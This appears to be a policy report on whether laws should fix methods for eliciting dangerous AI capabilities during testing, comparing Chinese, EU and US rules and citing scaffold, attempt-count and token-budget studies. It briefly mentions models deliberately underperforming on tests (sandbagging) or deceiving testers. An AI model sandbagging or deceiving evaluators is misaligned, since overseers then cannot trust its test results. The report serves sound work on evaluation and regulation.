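# Fixed rules for eliciting AI capabilities: how they go out of date and how law can keep them current

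## What is a fixed elicitation mandate, and why would a regulator want one?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or automating attacks on computer networks. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name the abilities they would treat as dangerous. If a test shows that a model has one of these abilities, the developer may add safeguards or delay the release. Governments have begun to require such tests, which raises the question of how much the law should specify about how companies run them.

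A *fixed elicitation mandate* is a legal requirement that sets the method or the amount of testing effort in advance. It might specify a number of attempts, a computing budget or a piece of software. Everyone then knows what the developer has to do. But researchers keep finding better ways to bring out a model's abilities, so a test that was thorough when the legislature wrote it can later miss things the model can do.

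### Why a score depends on the tester

Two teams can ask the same model the same questions and report different scores because they tested it differently. *Elicitation* is the work testers do to bring out a model's full abilities. They can reword the prompt, add worked examples, or tell the model to reason step by step before answering. They can add a *scaffold*, software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. They can allow more *test-time compute*, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further before testing it.

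The number of tries also affects the result. Suppose a model solves a task on 5% of its tries, the tries are independent, and the testers count the task as solved if any try succeeds. The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 5% for one try, 40% for ten and more than 99% for a hundred, with no change in the model. Which figure is relevant depends on the harm being considered. A person who can check each answer and easily try again is closer to the hundred-try case.

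A high score is better evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. If a model solves hard problems, and the testers have made sure that the answers were not in its training data, it can solve them. A failure has more possible explanations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on testing practice among the industry body's member AI developers, mentions two besides a real lack of ability. The model may refuse to engage with the question, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Weak testing can also cause a failure. Testing that reports less ability than the model could show with better methods is called *under-elicitation*.

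Developers have some protection against this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they run a test several times with varied prompts and compare different kinds of assessment of the same model. A biology test might ask both how one would synthesize a compound and what the procedure for making it is, so that the score reflects the model's knowledge rather than the wording of one question. These checks catch results that depend on the details of a single test, but they help less when every version has the same weakness, such as not giving the model the tools it needs.

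### Amounts, methods and results

A legislature that worries about under-elicitation can try to fix an amount, a method or a result.

An amount is a count of prompts or attempts, or a *fine-tuning budget*, which is the computation, data or money that the developer must use for further training for the test. Computation is often measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour of use of one of the graphics processors that run AI models. An amount measures only effort, so 500 GPU-hours of badly chosen training still count as 500.

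A rule that fixes a method names a particular scaffold or testing protocol. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that would require developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities "following the protocol set forth in" some document.

A rule could also set the result that elicitation must achieve. For example, it might require a developer's tests to bring out at least as much ability as a skilled outside team could. This is not a fixed elicitation mandate, because the developer may use any method that achieves the result, but someone then has to find out how much the outside team could have brought out.

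An invented clause will serve as the running example. No legislature has passed it:

> Before releasing a model, a developer must fine-tune it for 500 GPU-hours, allow it 10 attempts per task, and use version 1.0 of a named scaffold.

This clause fixes two amounts and one method. The fine-tuning budget is about three weeks on a single processor, or two and a half days on eight. The clause doesn't specify what data to train on or what level of performance the elicitation must reach. A developer could read the two numbers as minimums and do more. The scaffold requirement is more of a problem, because a company that runs version 2.0 has not, on a literal reading, done what the clause requires.

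### The case for fixing the method

Under the invented clause, a company knows what to budget for, and it can be sure it has complied once it has run the test and filed the records. An *open duty* instead states a goal or quality, such as "state of the art" elicitation, and leaves the method to be judged later. The company has to guess what a regulator or court will think of its testing, perhaps years afterwards. Depending on how cautious it is, it may spend far more or far less than they would have demanded.

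Breaches are also easy to prove. An inspector can use computer logs to check how many GPU-hours the developer used, how many attempts it allowed and which version of the scaffold it ran, without judging what a better test would have found. To enforce the open duty, the regulator would have to show that competent work would have revealed more. The most convincing way to do that is to get access to the model, hire people about as good as the developer's own, and run the better test. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators of advanced AI have limited expertise and access to information. If so, they may not enforce a duty that only experts can enforce.

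A common method would also let a regulator compare results across companies and from year to year. One common kind of test, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, judges a new model by whether it scores lower than an older one that a developer already considered safe enough to release. This works only if both models are tested the same way, and the Forum lists consistent prompting among the good practices for it. If one company allows ten attempts and its rival allows one, nobody can rank their models from the published scores.

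Comparable scores can still be too low, though. Two models tested with the same weak scaffold may be ranked correctly even if both score well below what they can do. That may be tolerable when a regulator wants to know which model is more capable, but it is a serious fault when the regulator wants to know whether either could help a novice make a weapon.

The strongest reason for a fixed method is probably that the developer has an interest in the outcome. A high score on a dangerous-capability test can oblige the company to build safeguards or hold back a product, so the company conducting the test is often better off if the model does badly. It can get that result without lying, by allowing fewer attempts, skipping the fine-tuning, or using last year's scaffold because the new one would take a fortnight to set up. Deadline pressure has the same effect on well-meaning people, and an outsider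 who sees only the final score cannot tell. The invented clause prevents the developer from making these choices below the minimum it sets.

Schuett and colleagues accept much of this. They say that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with high-level principles under close oversight, building up the regulator's capacity, and moving towards more specific rules over time. This recommendation depends heavily on their assumption that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules themselves. That seems right for a well-staffed agency with access to the models. An agency without either can't write a good rule or judge a company's testing, and may be better off with a crude clause it can enforce than a sensible one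 it can't. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if someone contests their assumptions.

### What rules and open duties cost

Economists who study law have worked on this choice since the 1970s, calling it a choice between "rules" and "standards". A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. This report uses "open duty" instead of "standard" to avoid confusion with a *technical standard*, which is a document in which a standards body sets out methods or specifications.

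Fon and Parisi's *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* reports that an early treatment, Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), held that a legislature should decide how to frame a law based on total cost, and expected rules to be more common where the regulated conduct varies little from case to case. Ehrlich and Posner also held that laws need more frequent revision when the world they regulate changes, and that detailed rules suffer more from unforeseen change than general ones do, so a legislature that chooses detailed rules should expect to rewrite them more often.

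Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to create than open duties but less work to apply afterwards, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges their conduct. His example in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) is a ban on releasing hazardous substances into the water. A government that wants to list the banned substances has to study them first, but after that a company or a judge need only consult the list. If the law simply forbids releasing "hazardous substances", others have to do that work later instead, perhaps many times over. Rules therefore work best where the same situation comes up often, as in Kaplow's example of dry cleaning, where there are many small firms and none is well placed to work out the effects of a solvent on its own.

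Kaplow's argument from frequency gives only modest support to the invented clause, because developers of the most advanced AI models, unlike dry cleaners, are few and large, and they know more about testing their models than the government does. The case for the clause has to rest more on ease of proof and on the developer's interest in a low score. Even these reasons call for some caution, because Kaplow noted that in areas such as tax evasion, making the law more specific in advance can make it easier to evade. A developer that wants a low score and knows the budget is 500 GPU-hours can use them to train the model on data that teaches it little.

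Kaplow was less worried than Ehrlich and Posner about rules going out of date. He agreed that the prospect of change makes a rule less beneficial, but thought the rule would still have some benefit, because it guides people in the meantime and the lawmaker can revise it when new information arrives. An open duty may adapt without being amended, but this burdens the people bound by it, who have to predict how it will adapt. He also doubted that rules change slowly in practice. He saw no sign that the many detailed rules in tax and environmental law change more slowly than applications of the general law of negligence.

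Tax law is a favourable example, however, because governments need revenue and so revise their tax codes often. No comparable need forces a legislature to revisit a number of GPU-hours set in law.

Fon and Parisi put the trade-off into a formula. A legislature chooses the level of detail, s, that makes the following as large as possible:

N·V(s, ω) − F(s, λ, κ) − N·C(s, σ, κ)

N is how often people apply the law. V is the average value of each application, which falls as the expected rate of obsolescence, ω, rises. F is the one-off cost of making the law, which grows with the law's detail, the difficulty of legislating, λ, and the complexity of the thing regulated, κ. C is the cost of judging each case, which falls as the law's detail and the specialization of the courts, σ, increase. Fon and Parisi assume that faster obsolescence also lowers the value of additional detail. The best level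 of detail then rises with N and falls with ω. When both N and ω rise, whether the best level of detail rises or falls depends on the size of each increase.

The formula seems to favour open duties for advanced AI, since N is small and ω is large. But it leaves out the possibility that a company gains from testing its own product poorly, which was the best argument for a fixed method. Also, λ depends partly on institutional design. In the model, detail is harder to add where legislating is harder, for example because of party bargaining or special procedures. If an agency can change the 500 to 5,000 without a new act of the legislature, detail becomes easier to supply and correct. Much of the disagreement between Kaplow and his predecessors depends on how quickly and easily someone can rewrite the rules.

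### The pacing problem

Fixed rules may be rewritten too late. Lawyers call this the *pacing problem*, the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Before the term existed, Bennett Moses, a law professor who writes on technological change, had already begun an article by remarking how often people say that law lags behind technology. *The Pacing Problem the Collingridge Dilemma Technological Determinism* (2018) credits the writer Larry Downes with the best statement of the problem, in a 2009 book: technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

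The term owes much to the Pacing Project, run by a group at Arizona State University. The project's main product was *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection of essays by lawyers, ethicists and engineers. Andrew Askland's introduction observes that regulations often address a "snapshot of a technology" that is already moving away from the regulators' description of it. Gary Marchant's chapter divides the problem into two parts: legislatures write laws as if the technology would stand still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have all become slower to react.

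One of Marchant's examples resembles the invented clause. The US Congress tied a schedule of clean-air obligations to the existing ozone limit and made no provision for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the limit periodically. When the agency changed the limit, the schedule no longer made sense. Naming "version 1.0" of a scaffold in a law would be a similar mistake, and arguably a worse one, because the version number implies that there will be another. Marchant listed several remedies, including sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, compulsory periodic reviews, faster rule-making, and regulation by principles instead of detailed prescriptions.

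In *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, Salvador (2026) reviewed 62 works and concluded that lag describes a process, while obsolescence is the condition of a particular rule. He defines a rule as obsolete when changed circumstances have made its underlying assumptions incorrect, so that it has become less likely to produce mainly desirable effects. The invented clause rests on the assumption that a model which fails a task after 500 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, with 10 attempts and version 1.0 of the scaffold, probably can't do it. Better elicitation could make that assumption false even if every developer still followed the clause exactly. Salvador distinguishes this loss of effectiveness from a loss of compliance, which matters to a regulator because the logs show whether developers complied, not whether the clause still works.

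Some people don't see slowness as a defect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers rushing to govern new technology may sacrifice the durability and generality of law, which let it apply to everyone across time and circumstance. This is an argument against naming a scaffold in a statute at all. It has less force against a specific rule that an agency can amend, though such a rule gives up some durability.

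## Which laws and codes fix how AI models are tested today?

The closest real counterpart to the invented clause is China's national technical standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to companies that offer AI services to the public for generating text, images, audio or video, and it sets numbers for almost every step of the test. The European Union imposes an open-ended duty to test at the state of the art. California and New York let developers choose their tests but require them to publish an account of their approach.

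### China: counted questions and a pass rate

Under the Chinese text, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that could draw unacceptable answers from the model. It picks at least 1,000 at random, and people check the model's answers against a list of 31 types of risk. The company then repeats this with another random sample of at least 1,000, using software to check the answers. The model passes if at least 90% of the answers in each sample contain none of the 31 risks.

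Eight of the risk types are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism or promoting terrorism. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include leaking trade secrets, invading privacy and giving badly inaccurate answers in services such as medical information. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 types and at least 20 on each of the rest. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

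A separate test checks what the model refuses to answer. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then samples 300 or more from each set. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that refuses every political question will fail. The company also has to update its questions at least once a month.

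These numbers don't all have the same force. The 90% pass rate is among the requirements in the body of the document. The size of the question banks, the monthly updates, the sample sizes and the two refusal rates are all in Appendix B, which is labeled "for Reference". A note under the pass rate refers readers to the appendix for the test method, but a company that wrote 1,500 questions instead of 2,000 would be departing from a reference method, not breaking a requirement in the body. This also weakens the 90% figure, because a company with mild questions could score 99% with a model that would fail a harder set.

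The document as a whole is also formally non-binding. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as a recommended national standard, indicated by the "T" in GB/T. In practice, companies probably have less freedom than this status suggests. According to its introduction, the document supports the filing and registration of AI services, and an official who reviews a filing may well expect to see the reference method. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the text, considers it unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in the Chinese industry.

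The numbers reached this position through two earlier versions. TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's standards administration, published a draft in October 2023, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). In February 2024 it published the final technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003.

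| | TC260 draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question bank | 2,000, required | 2,000, recommended | 2,000, reference appendix |
| Questions to refuse | 500, required | 500, required | 500, reference appendix |
| Questions to answer | 500, required | 500, recommended | 500, reference appendix |
| Monthly updates | none | recommended | reference appendix |
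| Acceptable answers | 90%, required | 90%, required | 90%, required |
| Refusal rates | 95% and 5%, required | 95% and 5%, required | 95% and 5%, reference appendix |

Over the next year and a half, the drafters changed the status of the quantities in the draft but not their values. In the 2024 version, TC260 separated provisions with "shall" from provisions with "should", and a company that missed a "should" could still receive a clean overall result. The 2025 version moved most of the numbers to the appendix and dropped one altogether. Under the 2024 text, a company had to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 text refers only to "a certain number of times", which the company sets and announces.

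The one addition, the monthly update, partly addresses the problem of ageing. The number 2,000 stays the same, but the questions are supposed to change. A company that follows this advice won't still be testing its 2027 model with questions from 2025, although the rule doesn't guarantee that the new questions will be better.

### Why the Chinese numbers aren't about dangerous capabilities

The Chinese test measures how often a service produces unacceptable content. It isn't designed to find the upper limit of what a model can do. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses should pass a content test, because the public never sees the answer. A test of dangerous capability has to measure what the model could do for someone who got around the refusal, for instance by fine-tuning the model.

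The document doesn't set the number of attempts per task, a fine-tuning budget, a scaffold or an amount of test-time compute, which are the settings that matter for that purpose. A bank of 2,000 questions gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate than a bank of 200 would, but it doesn't bring out more of the model's ability. The 10 attempts in the invented clause differ because they give the model more chances to succeed at the same task.

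In 2024, TC260 told companies in its general provisions to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test, quantity or pass mark to this advice, which appears in neither the 2023 draft nor the 2025 text. China's rules for testing AI models are the most exact of those considered here, but they don't mandate a fixed method for eliciting the abilities that worry people most.

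### The European Union: testing at the state of the art

The EU's AI Act regulates these abilities more directly. Article 55 covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations counts as one unless its provider successfully argues otherwise. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave badly.

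The two parts of that phrase are in tension. A protocol becomes standardised when enough people have agreed on it, which takes time, while the state of the art may be a technique that somebody published last month. The article doesn't name a protocol or set an amount of testing. As adopted in 2024, the Act let the European Commission enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

Independent experts filled in much of the detail in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) in 2025. A company can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't have to. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also records that xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey Article 55 and prove their compliance some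 other way.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test. It gives the techniques described in the previous section as examples, including fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolds, tools and changes to test-time compute, but doesn't specify how much of any of them is enough.

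The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time. A company therefore can't defend weak elicitation by showing that its competitors do the same. The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that "state of the art" is the only changing standard of this kind that the Code expressly requires for some of its central methods, including model evaluations. Working out what currently meets this standard is difficult enough that the organisation helped to write a memo on the question, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*.

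Appendix 3.2 also sets two minimums that depend on facts about the world instead of on a number. First, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. If those people are a criminal group that can fine-tune a model, the testers must fine-tune it at least as well as the group could. Under the invented clause, they would stop at 500 GPU-hours, which might be far more than a lone amateur could manage and far less than a government could.

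The second minimum is that testers must match the way people are likely to use the model. A company that plans to sell its model inside a coding agent has to test it with an equivalent scaffold and tools. The same applies if the company knows that customers already use similar models that way and can't rule out the same use of its own. The Code thus avoids the "version 1.0" problem, because when the product moves to version 2.0 of its scaffold, the company has to test the model with an equivalent of the new version.

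Neither minimum is easy to check. A company has to judge for itself what a criminal group can do, and it has an interest in a low estimate. The drafters could have reduced this freedom by describing the attacker in numbers in the elicitation rule, as they did for computer security. The Code's glossary describes a non-state attacker in that context as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

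### Twenty business days, and other numbers in the Code

Appendix 3.4, which covers the people and resources needed for testing, is the closest the Code comes to fixing an amount of testing. Evaluation teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The appendix gives 20 business days or more as an example of a suitable period for most risks and most kinds of test.

The binding word is "competently", so the 20 days are an example rather than a minimum, and the time needed varies with the risk and with how new the method is. A team that reruns a familiar test on a slightly changed model might finish properly in ten days, while a team that has to invent a test might need sixty and could not excuse poor work by saying it had taken twenty. The example still gives regulators a starting point, and a company that allowed its testers only a week would need to explain why.

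The other resources have no numerical requirements. Computing budgets must be "adequate", including for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. There must be enough engineers to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less able than it is. Testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, if appropriate. These provisions cover several common causes of under-elicitation without prescribing a procedure.

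Appendix 3.5 partly addresses the developer's interest in a low score by requiring that qualified outside evaluators also test the model, with adequate access, time and resources. A company is exempt if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. To use the second exception, the company must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on suitable light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. This resembles the relative capability assessment that the Frontier Model Forum described, and it has the same weakness. If the company under-elicits the new model, it may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need outside testers.

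### What happened to the Code's performance indicators

The Code's drafters first planned something more exact. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had three layers: broad commitments, measures under each commitment, and key performance indicators (KPIs) to track whether a company was carrying out the measures. Some KPIs were quantitative and others more qualitative. The experts who chaired the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the KPIs preliminary. The chairs said they had not had time to add more detail but still expected the final Code to be more specific, particularly in its KPIs.

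The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, removed the key performance indicators (KPIs), and the chairs warned readers not to expect any in the final version. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, so that companies would have to tell the regulator more about their actions. The drafting plan gives no separate reason for the change, although the chairs described the whole draft as an attempt to streamline and simplify the Code.

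Fear that quantitative indicators would go out of date may have contributed to the decision. Both drafts promised a "future-proof" Code and referred to a balance between specific commitments and the flexibility to update quickly. A list of quantitative indicators would probably have needed updating more often than anything else in the document. But the chairs did not give this reason, and complexity or opposition from companies could explain the decision equally well.

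The final Code sets many numerical requirements outside its rules on elicitation. Companies must, for example, encrypt a model's parameters with at least 256-bit security when they store or move them, and review who has access to them at least every six months. Engineers have had decades to agree on good practice in these areas. Testing for dangerous capabilities is much newer, and the drafters accepted in the third draft that finding the most effective ways to ensure safety "remains an evolving challenge".

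### California and New York: the developer describes its own tests

American state law is further from a fixed method. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it takes account of technical standards and industry best practice. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

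The law doesn't prescribe a test or an amount of elicitation, and it has no equivalent of the Code's state-of-the-art duty. A company could comply by describing weak elicitation accurately. The legislature seems to have relied on publicity to discourage this, since researchers, journalists and customers can read the framework and compare it with other companies' frameworks.

SB 53 can nevertheless make a company's own numbers legally binding. The company must follow the framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. A developer that wrote "500 GPU-hours of fine-tuning" into its framework would be bound by that figure until it published a revised framework with a justification. Revising a framework is much quicker than amending a statute. But the risk of a penalty gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave out exact figures,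 which makes it harder for outsiders to learn from the framework how hard the company tested its model.

New York's RAISE Act was more specific at first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail. The description had to address whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. These correspond closely to fine-tuning, test-time compute and scaffolds, but the bill did not set amounts for any of them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it close to the Californian law.

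### How common are fixed elicitation mandates?

None of these texts requires a set number of attempts, a fine-tuning budget or a named scaffold when a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers in these jurisdictions, at least, have not adopted a fixed elicitation mandate, though they might. Its problems are worth working out now because it's easier to design an updating procedure before a number becomes law than after companies have built their testing around it.

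Numbers are most likely to enter the rules through technical standards. Article 55 already refers to standardised protocols, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the Code might serve as a bridge until a "harmonised standard" is ready, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Standards bodies aim for methods that different laboratories can repeat with the same result, which is hard without specifying quantities.

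A number can also become a fixed rule in practice. The Code gives twenty business days only as an example, but a busy official may come to treat it as the test of compliance, and a company under deadline pressure may assume its testers need no more time. The Chinese reference appendix could have the same effect, whatever its formal status. If officials who review filings expect to see 2,000 questions, few companies will want to explain why they wrote fewer, and few will have a reason to write many more.

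## How quickly do elicitation methods go out of date?

A rule that fixes elicitation methods is out of date when competent testers could get noticeably more out of a model than the required methods do. Researchers may have found a better method for the same model, or a company may have released a model that needs a different one. Sometimes an existing method has only become cheaper, so criminals or amateurs can now afford what used to take a large laboratory's budget.

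If a new model scores higher than an old one with the same scaffold and number of attempts, the test has picked up the improvement and the rule has worked. The rule is out of date only if better testing would have raised the new model's score further. Published research often makes it hard to separate progress in models from progress in testing. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluated language models. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21% disclosed whether the testers had switched reasoning on. The median paper also tested models well behind the best then available. A legislature that takes its numbers from published research may therefore start with outdated ones.

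The best evidence on elicitation comes from experiments that keep the model the same and change how people test it.

### The named scaffold

InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, is an early example. Each puzzle is a "capture the flag" (CTF) exercise at about high-school level, in which the solver looks for text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The puzzles' creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40% of them. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported 29% for Gemini 1.0, another team reached 72%, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95%. The teams used different models and left out different puzzles, so better elicitation can't explain the whole rise.

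Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research also changed the scaffold around a single model, GPT-4o. With a basic scaffold that allowed ten actions and one attempt, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles, or 30%. Allowing ten attempts raised this to 50%. The team then had the model write out its reasoning before each action, a design called ReAct, which raised the score to 83%. The final version allowed 30 actions and five attempts, used a stronger model for planning, and solved 81 puzzles (95%). When GPT-4o did its own planning, it still solved 79 (93%).

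Much of this gain came from ReAct, which researchers had published before InterCode-CTF came out, so known methods could have elicited the ability from the start. A law that copied the ten-action scaffold in 2023 would already have been inadequate when it passed.

Scaffolds still matter for newer models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace compared ReAct with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and with another that writes a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures cut the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

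ReAct was the best of the three scaffolds for Opus on the easier questions and the worst on the harder ones, so a rule could not have named one best scaffold even for Opus alone. The exact differences may not carry over to ordinary use, because Starace kept the models' reasoning modes off and the ReAct scaffold had a different web tool from the other two.

Starace expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), where strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones, the gains did shrink as the tested model got stronger, because it made fewer errors that a scaffold could correct. The choice of tasks may explain the disagreement, since even a strong model makes many errors on hard enough questions. Dangerous-capability tests tend to use hard tasks, so it would be unwise to count on scaffolds mattering less as models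 improve.

A single scaffold is also unlikely to find everything a model can do. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best agent solved 147, at least one of the five solved 184, and all five solved only 52. Luck may explain some of the 37 additional problems, because five agents make five attempts at each one. But the small overlap suggests that the scaffold affects which problems a model can solve as well as how many.

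#### When a new model arrives

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, shows how a new model can make a good scaffold inadequate. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built by the benchmark's developers, almost 10 points more than in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Anthropic then released Opus 4.5, which scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. A rule that specified CORE-Agent because of the earlier result would have understated by 36 points the score of a model released less than four months later.

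The developers were unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. *DCAS* (2026) offers some support for the tuning explanation, since every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one scaffold that was not used in its training. If developers increasingly train a model and its scaffold together, a scaffold named in law will suit each new model less well.

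METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no such advantage for the commercial agents in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It compared Claude Code with ReAct on Opus 4.5. On GPT-5, it compared Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and picks the best. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither commercial agent was clearly better. METR cautioned that it had set up the two agents only roughly, and that people mostly use them interactively, while its tests run without human input.

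Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in one research scaffold and about the same as in another. Performance probably depends on how well a scaffold suits the model and the tasks, rather than on whether it is the newest or most elaborate.

METR deals with this by choosing a scaffold for each model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, pick a scaffold and fix any spurious failures, then run the main test. METR used to rely mainly on the Triframe and Modular scaffolds, but after moving to a new testing platform it used ReAct, which is very similar to Modular. A law that named Modular would now refer to software that its best-known user has dropped, even though the method is still in use.

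### Ten attempts per task

The earlier calculation for a 5% success rate works for any other rate. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task has an 18% chance of solving it within the 10 attempts that the invented clause requires, and a 98% chance within 200 attempts.

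Testers don't know p, so they estimate the result from repeated runs. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use a common measure called pass@k. If a model succeeds in c out of n runs, pass@k is the probability that k runs drawn at random from the n include at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, with one success in 12 runs, pass@6 is 50%. The measure can't cover more attempts than were run, so a team that ran each task ten times has not measured what 200 attempts would achieve.

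Testers also cannot put an average success rate for a whole test into the first formula, because more attempts help only with tasks that a model sometimes solves. METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If a model averages 2% because it always solves two tasks in a hundred and never solves the others, it will still score 2% after 200 attempts.

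Allowing few attempts can understate a model's capabilities, and by how much depends on the test. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify. They fitted a curve to its scores on professional-level CTF puzzles and estimated, by extrapolation, that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75%. With only ten attempts, the model would clearly have scored far lower.

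Whether 367 attempts are realistic depends on the attacker's situation. Someone searching a copy of a program for weaknesses can start again as often as they like, but someone attacking a live system may lock the account or alert the defenders after a few failures. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing these two cases separately, and a single number of attempts set in law can't cover both.

Ten attempts would have been an ordinary choice in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared what eight AI developers reported about their testing. Anthropic reported results over five attempts for one set of virology questions, OpenAI used 12 for its hacking tests, and Google DeepMind used between 10 and 50. The other five companies mentioned no elicitation methods. Even a modest legal minimum would at least have required them to disclose more.

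The right value of k, the number of attempts, rises as attempts become cheaper, though the formula stays the same. If the price of an attempt halves, an attacker who could afford 10 attempts can afford 20. For a task the model solves 2% of the time, that raises the chance of at least one success from 18% to 33%. For a task it solves half the time, the chance barely changes. A fixed k therefore goes out of date fastest for abilities that are just beginning to appear, which are often the ones a regulator most wants to learn about early.

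### The length of each attempt

The invented clause doesn't specify how long each attempt may last. Testers usually set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A developer could comply by making ten attempts and cutting each one off early.

Until late 2025, giving models more tokens would often have made little difference. Many models got stuck or lost track of what they were doing, and the extra tokens mostly added to the cost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular and found that extra tokens began to help with hacking tasks around November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only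 when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

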